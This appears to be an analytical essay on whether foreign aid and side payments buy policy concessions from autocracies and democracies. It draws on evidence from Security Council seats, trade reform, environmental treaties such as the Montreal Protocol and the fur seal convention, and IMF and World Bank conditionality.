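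The comparison isolates the effect of a seat only if countries do not win seats for reasons that also affect their growth. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that population was the only robust predictor of election. In one analysis, though, countries that had become less democratic over the previous four years were more likely to win a seat. They attribute this to a small number of mostly African cases and point out that African countries generally take turns. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are also more likely to be elected. Seats therefore do not go to countries at random, but no one has shown that the way countries are selected explains the slower growth.

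Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found little sign that the United States gained lasting influence over members. In the simple averages, members' military alliances became slightly more similar to those of the United States, but the difference was not significant when they compared similar countries. Members also did not vote significantly more often with the United States in the General Assembly. The payments may have bought support on particular Security Council resolutions, but there is little evidence that they bought a broader change of policy.

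### Does aid explain the harm?

Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, accept that autocracies tend to do worse after joining the Council but reject aid as the explanation. If aid causes the harm, members whose aid did not rise should escape it. Bashir and Lim found that these members also had poor outcomes, again especially in non-democracies.

They suggest two other explanations. A government on the Council may fear international sanctions less and so adopt more harmful policies. Or the election process may favour countries already heading for trouble, in a way researchers have not recognised.

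Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that aid is only one form of free resources, which they also call "easy money". Loans are another, since a ruler can spend the money now and leave a successor to repay it. In Nigeria and Guyana, two of Bashir and Lim's examples, aid fell after the country was elected to the Council, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith pointed out that both governments borrowed heavily. Nigeria's foreign debt rose from 4% of national income in 1976 to 20% in 1981, and Guyana's rose from 149% in 1980 to 238% in 1982.

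Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested this idea on a larger set of countries and found that Council membership was associated with extra foreign debt of about 7% of national income four years later. Among members, debt was lower by about 1% of national income for each additional 1% of GDP in aid. In countries outside the Council, extra aid went with slightly higher debt. This suggests that donors can use loans and aid as substitutes when they want a member's support.

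Their other objection is that Bashir and Lim measured changes in aid as percentages, which can be enormous when a country starts from almost nothing. Egypt, for example, received only about $100,000 from the United States in 1958, so even modest payments afterwards looked like a huge increase. The percentage is undefined for a country that had received no aid at all, so the measure excludes governments receiving aid for the first time, which are the cases that matter most to the theory.

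The criticism of the aid measure is convincing, but the argument about loans does not settle the dispute. The theory becomes hard to refute if harm counts as support for it whether or not aid rose, on the grounds that a ruler who received no extra aid may have borrowed instead. A fairer test, which the reply does not include, would look at members whose aid, borrowing and other easy money did not change. If autocracies in that group did as badly as other autocratic members, easy money could not be the main cause.

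The debt figures are also hard to interpret, because debt as a share of national income rises automatically when income falls. Guyana's economic decline could therefore partly explain the rise in its ratio. Falling income cannot explain most of the change in Nigeria's ratio, because the 19% fall in its income per person would have raised a debt of 4% of income to only about 5%.

The timing is consistent with both explanations. In the simple averages, only about a third of the four-year gap in growth had appeared by the end of a country's term. The rest appeared in the next two years, when American aid was mostly back to its usual level. Repression and bad investment can take time to damage an economy, but a country already in decline would show the same pattern.

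Both sides agree that autocracies do worse after winning a seat, and their dispute does not affect Kuziemko and Werker's finding that aid rises. It is still unclear whether the aid causes the harm. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith themselves cautioned in 2010 that they could not rule out another mechanism.

### Who gets the better of the bargain?

A deal can benefit both governments and still favour one of them. Wang (2021), in *Bargaining power and U.S. military aid in the post-cold war era*, tried to measure how the United States and the governments it aids divide the gains. He first estimated a baseline amount of military aid from each recipient's characteristics. He then attributed the difference between the baseline and the actual amount to the recipient's efforts to raise the price, American efforts to lower it, and chance.

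Bargaining left military aid an average of 4% below the baseline, with a median of 6% below, which gave the United States a slight advantage. But some recipients got much better deals than others.

The method measures bargaining only indirectly, through the pattern of differences that the recipients' characteristics do not explain. Anything important that the baseline omits may therefore look like skill or weakness in negotiation. For example, if the United States had a secret reason to value one country's cooperation, the extra aid might make that country look like a tough negotiator.

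Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a rich donor can always buy a policy at the ruler's minimum price. In the earlier example, the ruler's minimum was 2.1 million dollars and the donor was willing to pay up to 10 million. If they split the difference, the price would be about 6 million, nearly three times the minimum. A small coalition lowers the minimum, but the donor gets the full saving only if it has all the bargaining power.

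### Weaknesses in the theory itself

Measurement is a problem for the Security Council studies as well as for the OECD test. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared the effects of a seat in different regimes, they used a democracy score from the Polity dataset instead of a measure of coalition size. They counted every country that scored 0.7 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a non-democracy. Democracies also differ from autocracies in their courts, press and legislatures, any of which could limit the harm that aid does. The comparison puts monarchies, juntas and one-party states in the same group, so it cannot test the prediction that a large selectorate makes a concession cheaper.

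The theory's logic also has a problem. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that some of the theory's best-known results depend on "a few peculiar modeling choices" that its core assumptions do not justify. Without those choices, they show, the theory no longer clearly predicts that leaders with larger coalitions will rely on public goods to stay in power, or that democracies will avoid fighting each other.

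The result about public goods matters for aid because it supports the claim that leaders with large coalitions find it harder to compensate their supporters. If the result is not general, the difference in price can come only from the number of people who need compensation, and in the earlier calculations that difference can disappear when rulers spend the same total.

The rules of bargaining within the ruler's coalition could also affect the price of a deal. Suppose each supporter could demand a share of the aid, instead of only choosing between the ruler and a challenger. Since the ruler needs all of them, each would have a reason to hold out for more. Their demands could add up to more than the donor is willing to pay, and a deal that would benefit everyone might fail. This example, which is not from Arena and Nicoletti, shows why a small coalition may not guarantee a low price. A ruler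 who depends on ten powerful generals could find them harder to satisfy than a thousand officials whom he can easily replace.

### Payments for accepting deportees

The recent American agreements with governments that accept deportees who are not their own citizens look like the trades the theory describes. The United States is rich and has a large coalition, while Eswatini and Rwanda are much poorer, and their rulers face little electoral competition.

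The price per place was about 32,000 dollars in Eswatini and 30,000 in Rwanda, which does not show that a small coalition made the deals cheaper. The loyalty effect implies that a king should charge more than the leader of a dominant party, other things being equal. Eswatini's price was about 6% higher, but such a small difference between two countries is weak evidence for that effect. The similarity suggests that the United States may have offered roughly a standard rate. If so, the payments show only that each ruler's minimum was no higher than that rate.

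The concession may also have been small, because a few hundred arrivals do little material harm to most people in the receiving country. The agreements can still anger people over sovereignty and the treatment of detainees. A leader with a large coalition might have accepted a similar sum.

The form of the payment is more revealing because the theory predicts that small-coalition rulers will prefer fungible payments, which they can redirect to any use, including passing the money to supporters. Eswatini's finance minister said the country put its border-management money into the disaster agency's account. This suggests that the government had some freedom over how to use the money, but not that any of it reached the king's supporters.

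Ghana, which has competitive elections, seems to have received relief from visa restrictions instead. Easier travel benefits many people, including some who did not vote for the government, and the theory expects a leader with a large coalition to seek this kind of compensation. But the lower tariffs that may have helped persuade Eswatini and Uganda can also benefit many people outside a ruler's inner circle.

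The deals fit less well with the assumption that a concession benefits everyone in the donor country. Americans disagree strongly about deportation, and an American president may value the deals mainly because they please his own voters. If so, the concession is closer to a reward for those voters than to a public good.

Zimbabwe refused to take deportees, even though its ruler also depends on a small group. Perhaps the United States offered too little, or perhaps accepting would have lost him support among the people who keep him in power. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which governments the United States approached, what it offered each one, and what the governments that refused had asked for.

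## Can payments buy a contribution to a public good as well as a vote?

A vote at the United Nations is easy to buy because the buyer can see it and the seller has nothing left to do afterwards. Many international agreements can require continuing effort, such as keeping factories closed for decades or inspecting thousands of small businesses every year. Research on peacekeeping and trade reform suggests that autocrats find this effort harder to sell than a vote, but environmental treaties have used payments to get reluctant governments of very different kinds to join.

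### Three kinds of concession

| Concession | Example | What the payer can see | How the seller can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single visible act | A vote | The whole concession, on the day | Hardly at all, if payment follows the vote |
| Lasting visible restraint | A closed plant | Whether the plant is still closed | Reopen it, or build another elsewhere |
| Lasting effort that is hard to see | Enforcing a safety rule | Mostly the results, which come late and have other causes | Take the money and do little |

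A donor that has bought a vote need not care whether the ruler gives the money to his generals. But if the donor wants a safety rule enforced, at least some of the money has to pay for inspectors, and whatever the generals get leaves less for inspections.

A concession can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, anyone can check that a registered factory has closed, but making sure nobody opens an unregistered one takes continuing effort.

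### Votes from autocracies, peacekeeping from democracies

The political scientist Kazuto Ohtsuki built a formal model of which concessions a donor buys from which recipients. Some concessions, such as a vote, benefit only the donor. Others are costly contributions to a joint effort that benefits several countries, such as a peacekeeping operation. In the model, a leader who receives aid for a joint effort is tempted to divert it to projects that reward his supporters. Democratic institutions weaken that temptation, so the donor buys contributions to joint efforts from more democratic recipients and concessions that benefit only itself from less democratic ones.

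In selectorate theory, this is the same choice between private and public goods as before, but with a donor's money. Suppose a donor gives a government 10 million dollars to equip a battalion for a regional mission, and success would be worth 500 dollars to each person in the country. A ruler with 1,000 supporters would divert the money, because he could give each of them 10,000 dollars. If he had a million supporters, he could give each of them only 10 dollars, so he would equip the battalion.

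Diversion does more damage if the mission needs several countries. A neighbour that expects the first ruler to keep the money has no reason to risk its own soldiers, and the operation may never start. In Ohtsuki's model, a recipient that can commit to making an effort encourages the other participants to cooperate.

Ohtsuki tested the model on American-led coalitions that provided regional security and on how closely countries voted with the United States at the UN. The results fit the prediction. The United States bought cooperation in peacekeeping from more democratic recipients and votes in the General Assembly mostly from autocratic ones. It also faced a trade-off, because governments suited to one purpose tend to be poorly suited to the other.

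Other research makes both parts of this finding less certain. Gledhill argues in *Voted out* that democracies have become less willing than non-democracies to supply troops for UN peacekeeping since the 1990s, when missions began to use more force. In *International Peacekeeping Operations*, Sandler (2017) attributes troop contributions largely to benefits specific to the contributing country. The UN also reimburses governments for the soldiers they send, which may appeal to a ruler who needs to keep his army paid. These findings can be consistent with Ohtsuki's, because coalitions organised by the United States are not UN missions. The number of soldiers also doesn't measure how hard they work, so an autocrat might send more troops but get less effort from them.

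The evidence on votes is a more direct challenge. In *Democracy and multilateralism*, Carter and Stone (2015) used a statistical model designed to separate what governments want from how they respond to pressure. They found that poor democracies disagree with American positions more than autocracies do and are more willing to risk losing aid to take a symbolic stand. Yet democracies vote with the United States more often, which Carter and Stone think is because American threats and promises about aid are more credible when made to democracies. If they are right, American aid buys some votes from democracies, even though autocrats have less to object to.

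That result depends on a disputed method. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2020) argues that Carter and Stone's approach is valid only if a donor and a recipient interact only once. But the same governments deal with each other over hundreds of votes, and one year's vote can affect the next year's aid.

### Aid for trade reform

A trade agreement with a rich partner can require a government to open its markets, protect patents and sell state companies. The country may gain in the long run, but protected firms and their workers lose at once and might force the government to reverse course. In *Easing the Pain of Adjustment?* (2010), Leonardo Baccini and Johannes Urpelainen proposed that donors give aid to help governments through this period. They predicted that only democracies would receive it, because a donor cannot trust an autocrat to spend fungible money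 on compensating the losers. He could instead give it to his coalition and abandon the reform.

They examined aid from the United States and the European Union to 125 developing countries between 1990 and 2007, and 39 trade agreements that those countries signed with either donor. They estimated how much a country's aid changed in the year of signing and the four years after it, and allowed the change to vary with the country's democracy score, which runs from 0 for a full autocracy to 20 for a full democracy. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, population and other characteristics.

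For a full democracy, aid roughly tripled. The increase was statistically significant for countries scoring 14 or more, but it was temporary. Countries that had signed at least five years earlier received less aid than before. Growth and unemployment made no consistent difference, which suggests that donors were not simply responding to hardship. Croatia, which scored 18, signed with the EU in 2001, and its aid from the EU rose from $26.7 million in 2000 to $74.8 million in 2006. Mexico, which scored 10, signed the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1992. Its aid from the United States fell from $24.9 million in 1991 to $11 million in 1992 and did not return to its 1991 level until 1996.

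The estimates for autocracies are much less precise than this contrast suggests. The coefficients in *Easing the Pain of Adjustment?* imply that an agreement cut a full autocracy's aid by about 37%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of more than 90% to a fivefold increase. The effect is estimated to grow by 0.085 with each point of democracy, with a standard error of 0.063, which is not significant by the usual standard. The data therefore show that democracies received more aid after signing, but do not firmly establish that autocracies were treated differently.

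Differences in need could also explain part of the pattern. In the 2010 draft, Baccini and Urpelainen argued that resistance to reform might be at least as strong in autocracies as in democracies. In a later version of the abstract, they say that democracies need the assistance more. If so, autocracies may have received less because they needed less, whether or not donors trusted them.

The draft's evidence on reform itself fits the theory poorly. Baccini and Urpelainen looked for unusually deep changes in freedom to move capital, protection of intellectual property, and privatisation. Only five countries had such changes in all three areas, and three of them, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, were not democracies. Egypt and Jordan were already receiving a great deal of American aid for security reasons, which may have helped. But their rulers apparently delivered demanding reforms without the kind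 of extra payment that full democracies received.

### How much of the autocrat's price advantage survives

Both studies consider whether a ruler delivers what he promised, as well as the earlier question of price. In the worked example, the ruler with 1,000 supporters charged 2.1 million dollars and the one with 4,000 charged 8.4 million. Suppose the first ruler keeps his promises only 10% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The donor then pays an average of 21 million dollars for each concession it gets from the first ruler and 10.5 million for each one from the second. Both rulers can deliver a vote on the day, so a vote from the first costs a quarter as much as one from the second.

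The first ruler remains the better buy as long as he is at least a quarter as likely to deliver as the second. Diversion therefore has to be severe to cancel a large price difference. Neither Ohtsuki nor Baccini and Urpelainen measured how often different kinds of recipients delivered.

When the donor is paying for effort that is hard to see, these findings limit the claim that autocrats are the better sellers. Autocrats are still as willing to take the money, but the donor can expect less for it. The tripling of aid to democracies is consistent with the claim, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also predicted that recipients with larger coalitions would receive larger sums. Autocracies that sign and receive nothing extra would be harder to explain, but the trade study's estimates are weakest for them. Carter and Stone's result does contradict the claim, because it concerns votes, where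 diversion does not matter and autocrats should have their clearest advantage.

Environmental provisions in trade agreements seem to attract payments too. In *Do greener trade agreements call for side-payments?*, Brandi, Morin and Stender (2022) studied aid to 147 developing countries between 2002 and 2017 and found that countries received more aid while negotiating agreements with more of these provisions. Aid given before signing may help secure participation, but it cannot depend on what the recipient does later.

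### Why payments widen participation

The economist Scott Barrett has tried to explain why some environmental treaties attract nearly every country and others very few. In his account, no authority can force a government to join, so each government compares membership with staying outside, where it can enjoy cleaner air or a recovering ozone layer while others pay. Sunstein (2019), comparing ozone depletion and climate change, points out that no nation can make much progress on either problem alone.

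Payments help when countries differ. Suppose that cutting pollution would cost a poor country 6 million dollars and benefit it by only 1 million, while each of ten rich countries would gain 2 million from the cut. The poor country would not act by itself, because it would lose 5 million. The rich countries would gain 20 million between them, so they could easily cover that loss. If all the countries were alike, none would have this reason to pay another. Dong's *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* surveys the theoretical literature and finds that transfers can do little for cooperation among similar countries but often help among dissimilar ones. A later model, *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, shows that differences between countries do not increase cooperation much without side payments.

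Paying creates a second free-rider problem. In the example, the rich countries pay half a million each. If one refuses and the other nine make up the difference, the one that refused still gains its 2 million. Paying countries to act outside the treaty can also backfire, because it gives them less reason to join. Barrett proposes combining payments with a penalty for staying outside, such as a ban on trade with non-members. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, a pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange, Barrett (2009) credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement.

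### Shares in the fur seal harvest

*The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation* (Barrett 2003), a book chapter, examines one of the earliest treaties of this kind. It protected fur seals, which breed on a few North Pacific islands that belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Before the treaty, the herds were collapsing. Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the seals at sea, where crews could not tell males from females and lost many of the animals they shot.

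In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia agreed to a one-year ban on hunting at sea, but it could take effect only if Great Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, also joined. According to *North Pacific Sealing Convention*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, Britain declined first to attend the conference and then to join the agreement. The agreement never came into force.

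The four governments signed a permanent arrangement in 1911. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* banned hunting at sea and compensated those who gave it up with part of the catch on land:

- The United States and Russia each gave 15% of their skins to Canada and 15% to Japan.
- Japan gave 10% of its own, smaller catch to each of the other three.
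- The United States advanced 200,000 dollars each to Britain and Japan, which it recovered by holding back skins of the same value.

A share gave Canada and Japan a reason to want the herds to recover, because their income would grow with the number of seals. But the owners of the islands might stop hunting and leave their partners with nothing, so the treaty set minimums. The United States owed Britain and Japan at least 1,000 skins each in any ordinary year, or 10,000 dollars each if it banned the killing. It could stop without paying only if its herd fell below 100,000. Russia and Japan could suspend hunting in the first five years, but after that they normally had to take at least 5% of their seals annually. The shares were "gross in number and value", so an owner could not hand over only the poorest skins.

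The treaty also made cheating unprofitable. Members' navies could seize ships caught hunting at sea, members had to close their ports to sealers, and nobody could import a North Pacific sealskin without an official mark showing that it came from a legal catch. Patrols could see ships hunting and customs officers could spot smuggled skins, so governments could check whether other members were holding back.

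The convention took effect on 15 December 1911 and lasted until 23 October 1941, according to the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. It ended after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. By then the American herd had grown from roughly 200,000 animals to well over a million. The difference between 1897 and 1911 is consistent with payment having brought Britain in, although the herds were also in worse condition by 1911, so there was less to lose by stopping.

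The treaty provides little evidence about coalition size, because its most autocratic member, the Russian Empire, was mainly a payer, and Britain, one of the two main recipients, had a parliamentary government. The tsar had a private reason to pay for the protection of Russia's seals, since they were worth more to his treasury alive than if foreigners shot them at sea.

### The Multilateral Fund

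The Montreal Protocol originally offered developing countries a ten-year delay in complying and the promise of assistance, but no fund. It also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. These restrictions put less pressure on China and India, which had huge domestic markets and could make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting gases, for their own refrigerators and foam. Both refused to join without financial help.

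In London in June 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries contribute to it on a scale based on UN dues. Its first budget was 160 million dollars over three years, with up to 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. By the end of 2020, around 45 countries had paid in more than 4 billion dollars.

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the additional cost of doing without the banned chemical. For example, a refrigerator factory might need 1 million dollars of new equipment and 200,000 dollars more for a replacement gas over the first few years, but save 100,000 dollars elsewhere, for an incremental cost of 1.1 million dollars. If a foreign company owns 30% of the factory, the Fund pays only the other 70%, or 770,000 dollars. It also sets cost limits for each industry, such as 13.76 dollars per kilogram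 of CFCs eliminated in making household refrigerators. To discourage companies from building plants in order to be paid to convert them, it refused to cover any capacity installed after 25 July 1995.

This formula does not depend on how many supporters a ruler has. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China 150 million dollars and India 82 million to shut down their production of CFCs over about ten years. China was making about 45,000 tonnes a year and India about 22,600, so the price per tonne of annual production was similar for a one-party state and a democracy, at roughly 3,300 dollars in China and 3,600 in India. We can't infer the lowest price either government would have accepted, because both were bargaining over estimates of industrial cost and knew what the Fund usually paid.

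The form of payment also helped with the problem that Ohtsuki described. UN agencies and the World Bank delivered much of the money to factories as equipment for a particular conversion. A ruler can still favour his supporters' companies, but he cannot easily turn such equipment into cash for his generals. China was paid in instalments for closing CFC plants, and auditors checked production at the registered plants.

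### Credits for destroying HFC-23

A different scheme paid factories to destroy a gas, which gave them a reason to make more of it. The gas, HFC-23, is a waste product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a factory in a developing country that burned its HFC-23 earned one credit for each equivalent tonne of carbon dioxide. The official accounting at the time treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits. Companies in rich countries bought the credits to meet their emissions targets.

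Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and produces 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, or 3% of that amount. Burning all the HFC-23 earns 3.51 million credits. At 10 euros each, the credits are worth about 35 million euros, while burning the gas costs well under 1 million. If engineers improve the process and cut the HFC-23 to 1.5%, the factory loses half its income from credits.

Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that buyers would spend 4.7 billion euros on credits for a clean-up that would have cost about 100 million. Factories could earn nearly twice as much from credits as from selling the refrigerant. Only 19 plants took part, 11 of them in China and five in India, but by 2010 they had produced about half of all the credits issued by the mechanism. China's government taxed this income at 65%, so it gained directly from the excess payment.

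To limit this danger, the rules excluded new plants and capped both the output and the waste ratio that could earn credits, but factories still had a reason to produce up to the caps. In 2011, Lambert Schneider, a researcher on carbon markets, compared monitoring reports and found that two plants had generated less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. In 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found stronger evidence at Russian plants under a related scheme, where waste rose to unprecedented levels when producing more of it earned more credits.

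The mechanism's board lowered the permitted waste ratio from 3% to 1% in 2011, and the European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits from May 2013. That ended the overpayment but also removed the reason to run the incinerators. India ordered its producers in 2016 to destroy the gas at their own expense, and China also reported large reductions. The two countries' reports implied that global emissions had fallen by almost 90% between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements published by Kieran Stanley and colleagues in 2020 showed instead that emissions had reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

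The payment failed because the buyer measured success against a level of waste that the seller controlled. This is a different problem from a ruler diverting the money. A government could deliberately exploit the same weakness by threatening to do more of something harmful unless others pay.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

China finished closing its registered CFC plants in 2007, more than two years early. It had received the 150 million dollars for ending production, and the Fund had approved about 54 million more to move its foam industry away from CFC-11, a gas that makes bubbles in insulating foam. Countries were supposed to stop producing CFC-11 for almost all uses by 2010.

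In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported a change in the agency's measurements from remote stations such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before. Old refrigerators and buildings leak the gas, but the change was too large and sudden for leaks to be a likely explanation. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that the source was probably new production in eastern Asia.

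Two other investigations narrowed the search. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitute. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with models of the wind. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The amount produced must have been larger than the amount emitted, because much of the gas stays in the foam for years.

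None of this shows that China's leaders approved the production. The Fund paid to close known plants, and those plants did close. To keep small, hidden producers from replacing them, local officials had to keep searching for them long after most of the money had been spent. The Fund's auditors could not see that effort by visiting registered plants.

After the reports, China inspected more than a thousand companies, prosecuted some of those responsible and destroyed illegal production sites. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. Exposure and enforcement seem to have ended the violation without any new payment for CFC-11. However, China was still receiving money from the Fund to phase out HCFCs and had a reason to protect that funding.

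Researchers could trace the gas partly because the two island stations lie downwind of eastern China. Much of the world has no such station nearby, and the source of the rest of the increase remains uncertain.

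## When does a paid ruler keep the bargain?

A ruler who has already been paid in full has no future payments to lose, unlike China when it cracked down on illegal CFC-11. This can create a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one expects the other to break it later. Yearly payments can help, but only if they are large enough and the ruler believes they will continue.

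### The compliance condition

Suppose a donor pays a ruler p dollars a year for a policy concession. If the ruler cheats, he gains something worth g dollars, but with probability q the donor catches him and never pays him again. The ruler values a dollar next year at d dollars today.

Next year's payment is therefore worth d × p to him now, the following year's is worth d² × p, and so on. The whole series adds up to:

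dp + d²p + d³p + … = dp / (1 − d)

If he cheats, he loses all of this with probability q. He complies if his expected loss is at least as large as his gain:

d × q × p / (1 − d) ≥ g

The smallest payment that keeps him honest is g(1 − d) / (dq).

The weight d is the ruler's patience multiplied by his chance of staying in office and by the chance that the donor still pays. Suppose he values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, has a 95% chance of surviving each year in office, and is certain that the donor will pay as long as he complies. Then d is 0.95 × 0.95 × 1, or 0.9025, and the future payments are worth about 9.3 times one year's payment. If he could gain 1 billion dollars by cheating and the donor would catch him half the time, the donor has to pay at least 216 million dollars a year to make complying worthwhile.

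Now suppose there is only an 80% chance each year that the donor keeps the arrangement going. This reduces d to 0.722, and the future payments are worth 2.6 times one year's payment, so the donor has to pay 770 million dollars a year for the same concession.

Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption from the first.

| Situation | Payment needed per year |
|---|---|
| Donor certain to pay, catches 50% of cheating | $216 million |
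| Donor catches 90% of cheating | $120 million |
| Donor catches 10% of cheating | $1,080 million |
| Ruler has an 80% chance of surviving each year | $632 million |
| Donor has an 80% chance of continuing each year | $770 million |

An 80% chance of continuing the deal each year is not especially low for a democratic donor. If a new government takes over every four years and has a 50% chance of cancelling the deal, the average chance of continuing is about 84% a year, and the donor has to pay about 635 million dollars.

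The calculation assumes that a donor who stops paying never starts again. If the donor instead had a 20% chance of missing each payment but always resumed paying, 270 million dollars a year would be enough. A ruler can tolerate an occasional missed payment far more easily than the risk that the arrangement will end.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the gain from cheating as a single sum, but many temptations recur. If the ruler has closed a factory that would earn him 1 billion dollars a year, he can reopen it for good once the donor stops paying. Getting caught then costs him the payments but also frees him from the bargain, so the condition becomes:

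d × q × (p − g) / (1 − d) ≥ g

Even with a reliable donor, the ruler now needs 1.216 billion dollars a year. The first billion replaces the income he gives up, and the other 216 million deters him from secretly running the factory while he collects the payment. The smaller figures in the table apply only to one-off temptations, such as selling a stockpile he promised to destroy.

A donor also has to punish the cheating it detects. If it detects 90% of violations but cuts off payments after only a third of those, q is 0.3 and the payment needed rises from $120 million to $360 million.

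The cheating may be done by private companies rather than the ruler, as with the hidden CFC-11 producers in eastern China. In that case, g is whatever the ruler saves or avoids by not looking for them, including the anger of officials who profit from the illegal trade.

Finally, the formula assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the ruler, however rich he already is, and that the payments do not affect his chance of staying in office. Research on aid suggests that both assumptions can be badly wrong.

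### Other sources of income

The World Bank has kept records for decades on whether borrowers do what their agreements require. Girod and Tobin (2016), in *Take the Money and Run*, used the records from 1964 to 2010 to study why some governments comply. They point out that many strategically important countries complied and many unimportant ones did not. This conflicts with a common explanation that donors enforce conditions only on countries that matter little to them strategically. In the formula, that explanation would give a strategically important ruler a low q. Girod and Tobin argue that a government's other major sources of revenue, such as foreign investment and natural resources, change its incentive to comply, and they found strong support for this.

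Foreign investment can give a ruler another reason to keep an agreement. A company deciding whether to build a factory may take a broken agreement with the World Bank as a warning that the government will break its other promises. If cheating would also cost the ruler in the example 150 million dollars a year in lost investment, the donor would need to pay only 66 million instead of 216 million. This may explain Girod and Tobin's point that donors can secure compliance for reasons that have nothing to do with more aid.

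Oil and mineral income does not depend on the World Bank's opinion in the same way. Suppose the ruler's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his income, as it did for the supporters in the earlier example. A payment of 216 million dollars then adds about nine times as much satisfaction for a ruler with 1 billion dollars of other income as for one with 10 billion. Oil income therefore weakens the donor's position if the ruler is tempted by something other than money, such as a weapon or the loyalty of a powerful general. If he would cheat only for money, his oil income also makes cheating less attractive.

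Money from a rival donor could weaken the threat more directly. Watkins (2022), in *Undermining conditionality?*, argues that Chinese aid makes African governments less dependent on Western donors and those donors' threats less credible. Competition may also affect what a donor asks for. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached 15% fewer conditions to its loans for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Clarke and Dolan (2020), however, found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the Bank's conditions were.

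### Do democracies respond more to conditions?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank often lend on condition that a government changes its policies, a practice known as conditionality. Many borrowers do not finish what they agreed to do, according to the figures Montinola (2010) reviews in *When Does Aid Conditionality Work?*. Governments completed only 14 of 30 IMF programmes from 1974 to 1984, and fewer than half of those 14 in their original form. They completed 56% of IMF programmes between 1992 and 1998, and about two-thirds of the World Bank's structural adjustment programmes between 1980 and 1995.

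Some governments did carry out difficult reforms. Nicaragua adopted an IMF and World Bank programme in 1991, and its deficit fell from 20% of GDP in 1990 to 8% in 1996. Montinola argues that conditions work better in democracies because an elected leader needs so many supporters that he has to spend aid almost as soon as it arrives, and a delayed payment could lose him the next election. A ruler who depends on a small coalition can keep his supporters for less and save the rest of the aid for a crisis.

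Those savings gradually weaken the donor's threat. If the ruler in the example saved half of his 216 million dollars a year, after ten years he would have 1.08 billion, enough to replace the donor's payments for five years. In the formula, p would still be 216 million, but he would fear losing it much less.

There is some evidence that elites save aid abroad. *Elite capture of foreign aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) found that deposits in offshore bank accounts rise when aid arrives. But a general increase in deposits could mean that rulers are saving for a political crisis or that officials are simply stealing.

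To test her argument, Montinola studied 68 countries from 1980 to 1999. She looked at whether governments improved their budgets after receiving low-cost loans and grants from the IMF and the World Bank, which usually required them to reduce their deficits. She left foreign grants out of government revenue so that the aid itself would not count as an improvement in the budget.

In full democracies, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation) improved the budget balance by about 5% of national income in the long run. In countries that scored 0.75 on the original index of coalition size, the improvement was about 3%. Below that level, aid had no statistically significant effect. The results were similar with a different measure of democracy and after accounting for a country's strategic value to powerful donors.

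For the most autocratic countries, the estimate was negative but imprecise, with a coefficient of −2.72 and a standard error of 2.00. In an earlier draft of *When Does Aid Conditionality Work?*, Montinola (2007) counted aid from all donors and found clearer harm. A large increase in aid worsened the budgets of the most autocratic countries by 2.4% of national income, perhaps because their rulers used it to replace taxes or pay for extra spending. In both versions, aid did more for budgets in democracies, but it remains unclear whether it made them worse in autocracies.

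A budget is also only an indirect measure of compliance. Montinola expects autocrats to disguise some of their savings as government spending. If they do, an autocracy's accounts could look bad even after it raised all the taxes it promised. The World Bank's own compliance records avoid this problem, which is one reason to give weight to Girod and Tobin's finding that other income matters.

### Secure and insecure rulers

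In the formula, a ruler who expects to stay in power needs smaller payments to keep the bargain because he expects to collect more of them. Wright (2008), in *To invest or insure?*, studied how a dictator's time horizon, meaning how much longer he expects to hold power, affects his use of aid. Wright argues that a secure dictator has reason to invest in public goods, whereas an insecure one spends more on repression and on buying off opponents, and tries to build up a private fortune before he falls. The data seemed to support this, since aid raised economic growth under dictators with long time horizons and reduced it under those with short ones.

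Kilby and Kline repeated that analysis in *To Invest or Insure?* and found that the benefit of aid to growth under secure dictators depended on two observations of Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect on growth under secure dictators but still reduced it under insecure ones. A donor worried about waste therefore has good reason to avoid insecure dictators, but much less reason to expect secure ones to use the money well.

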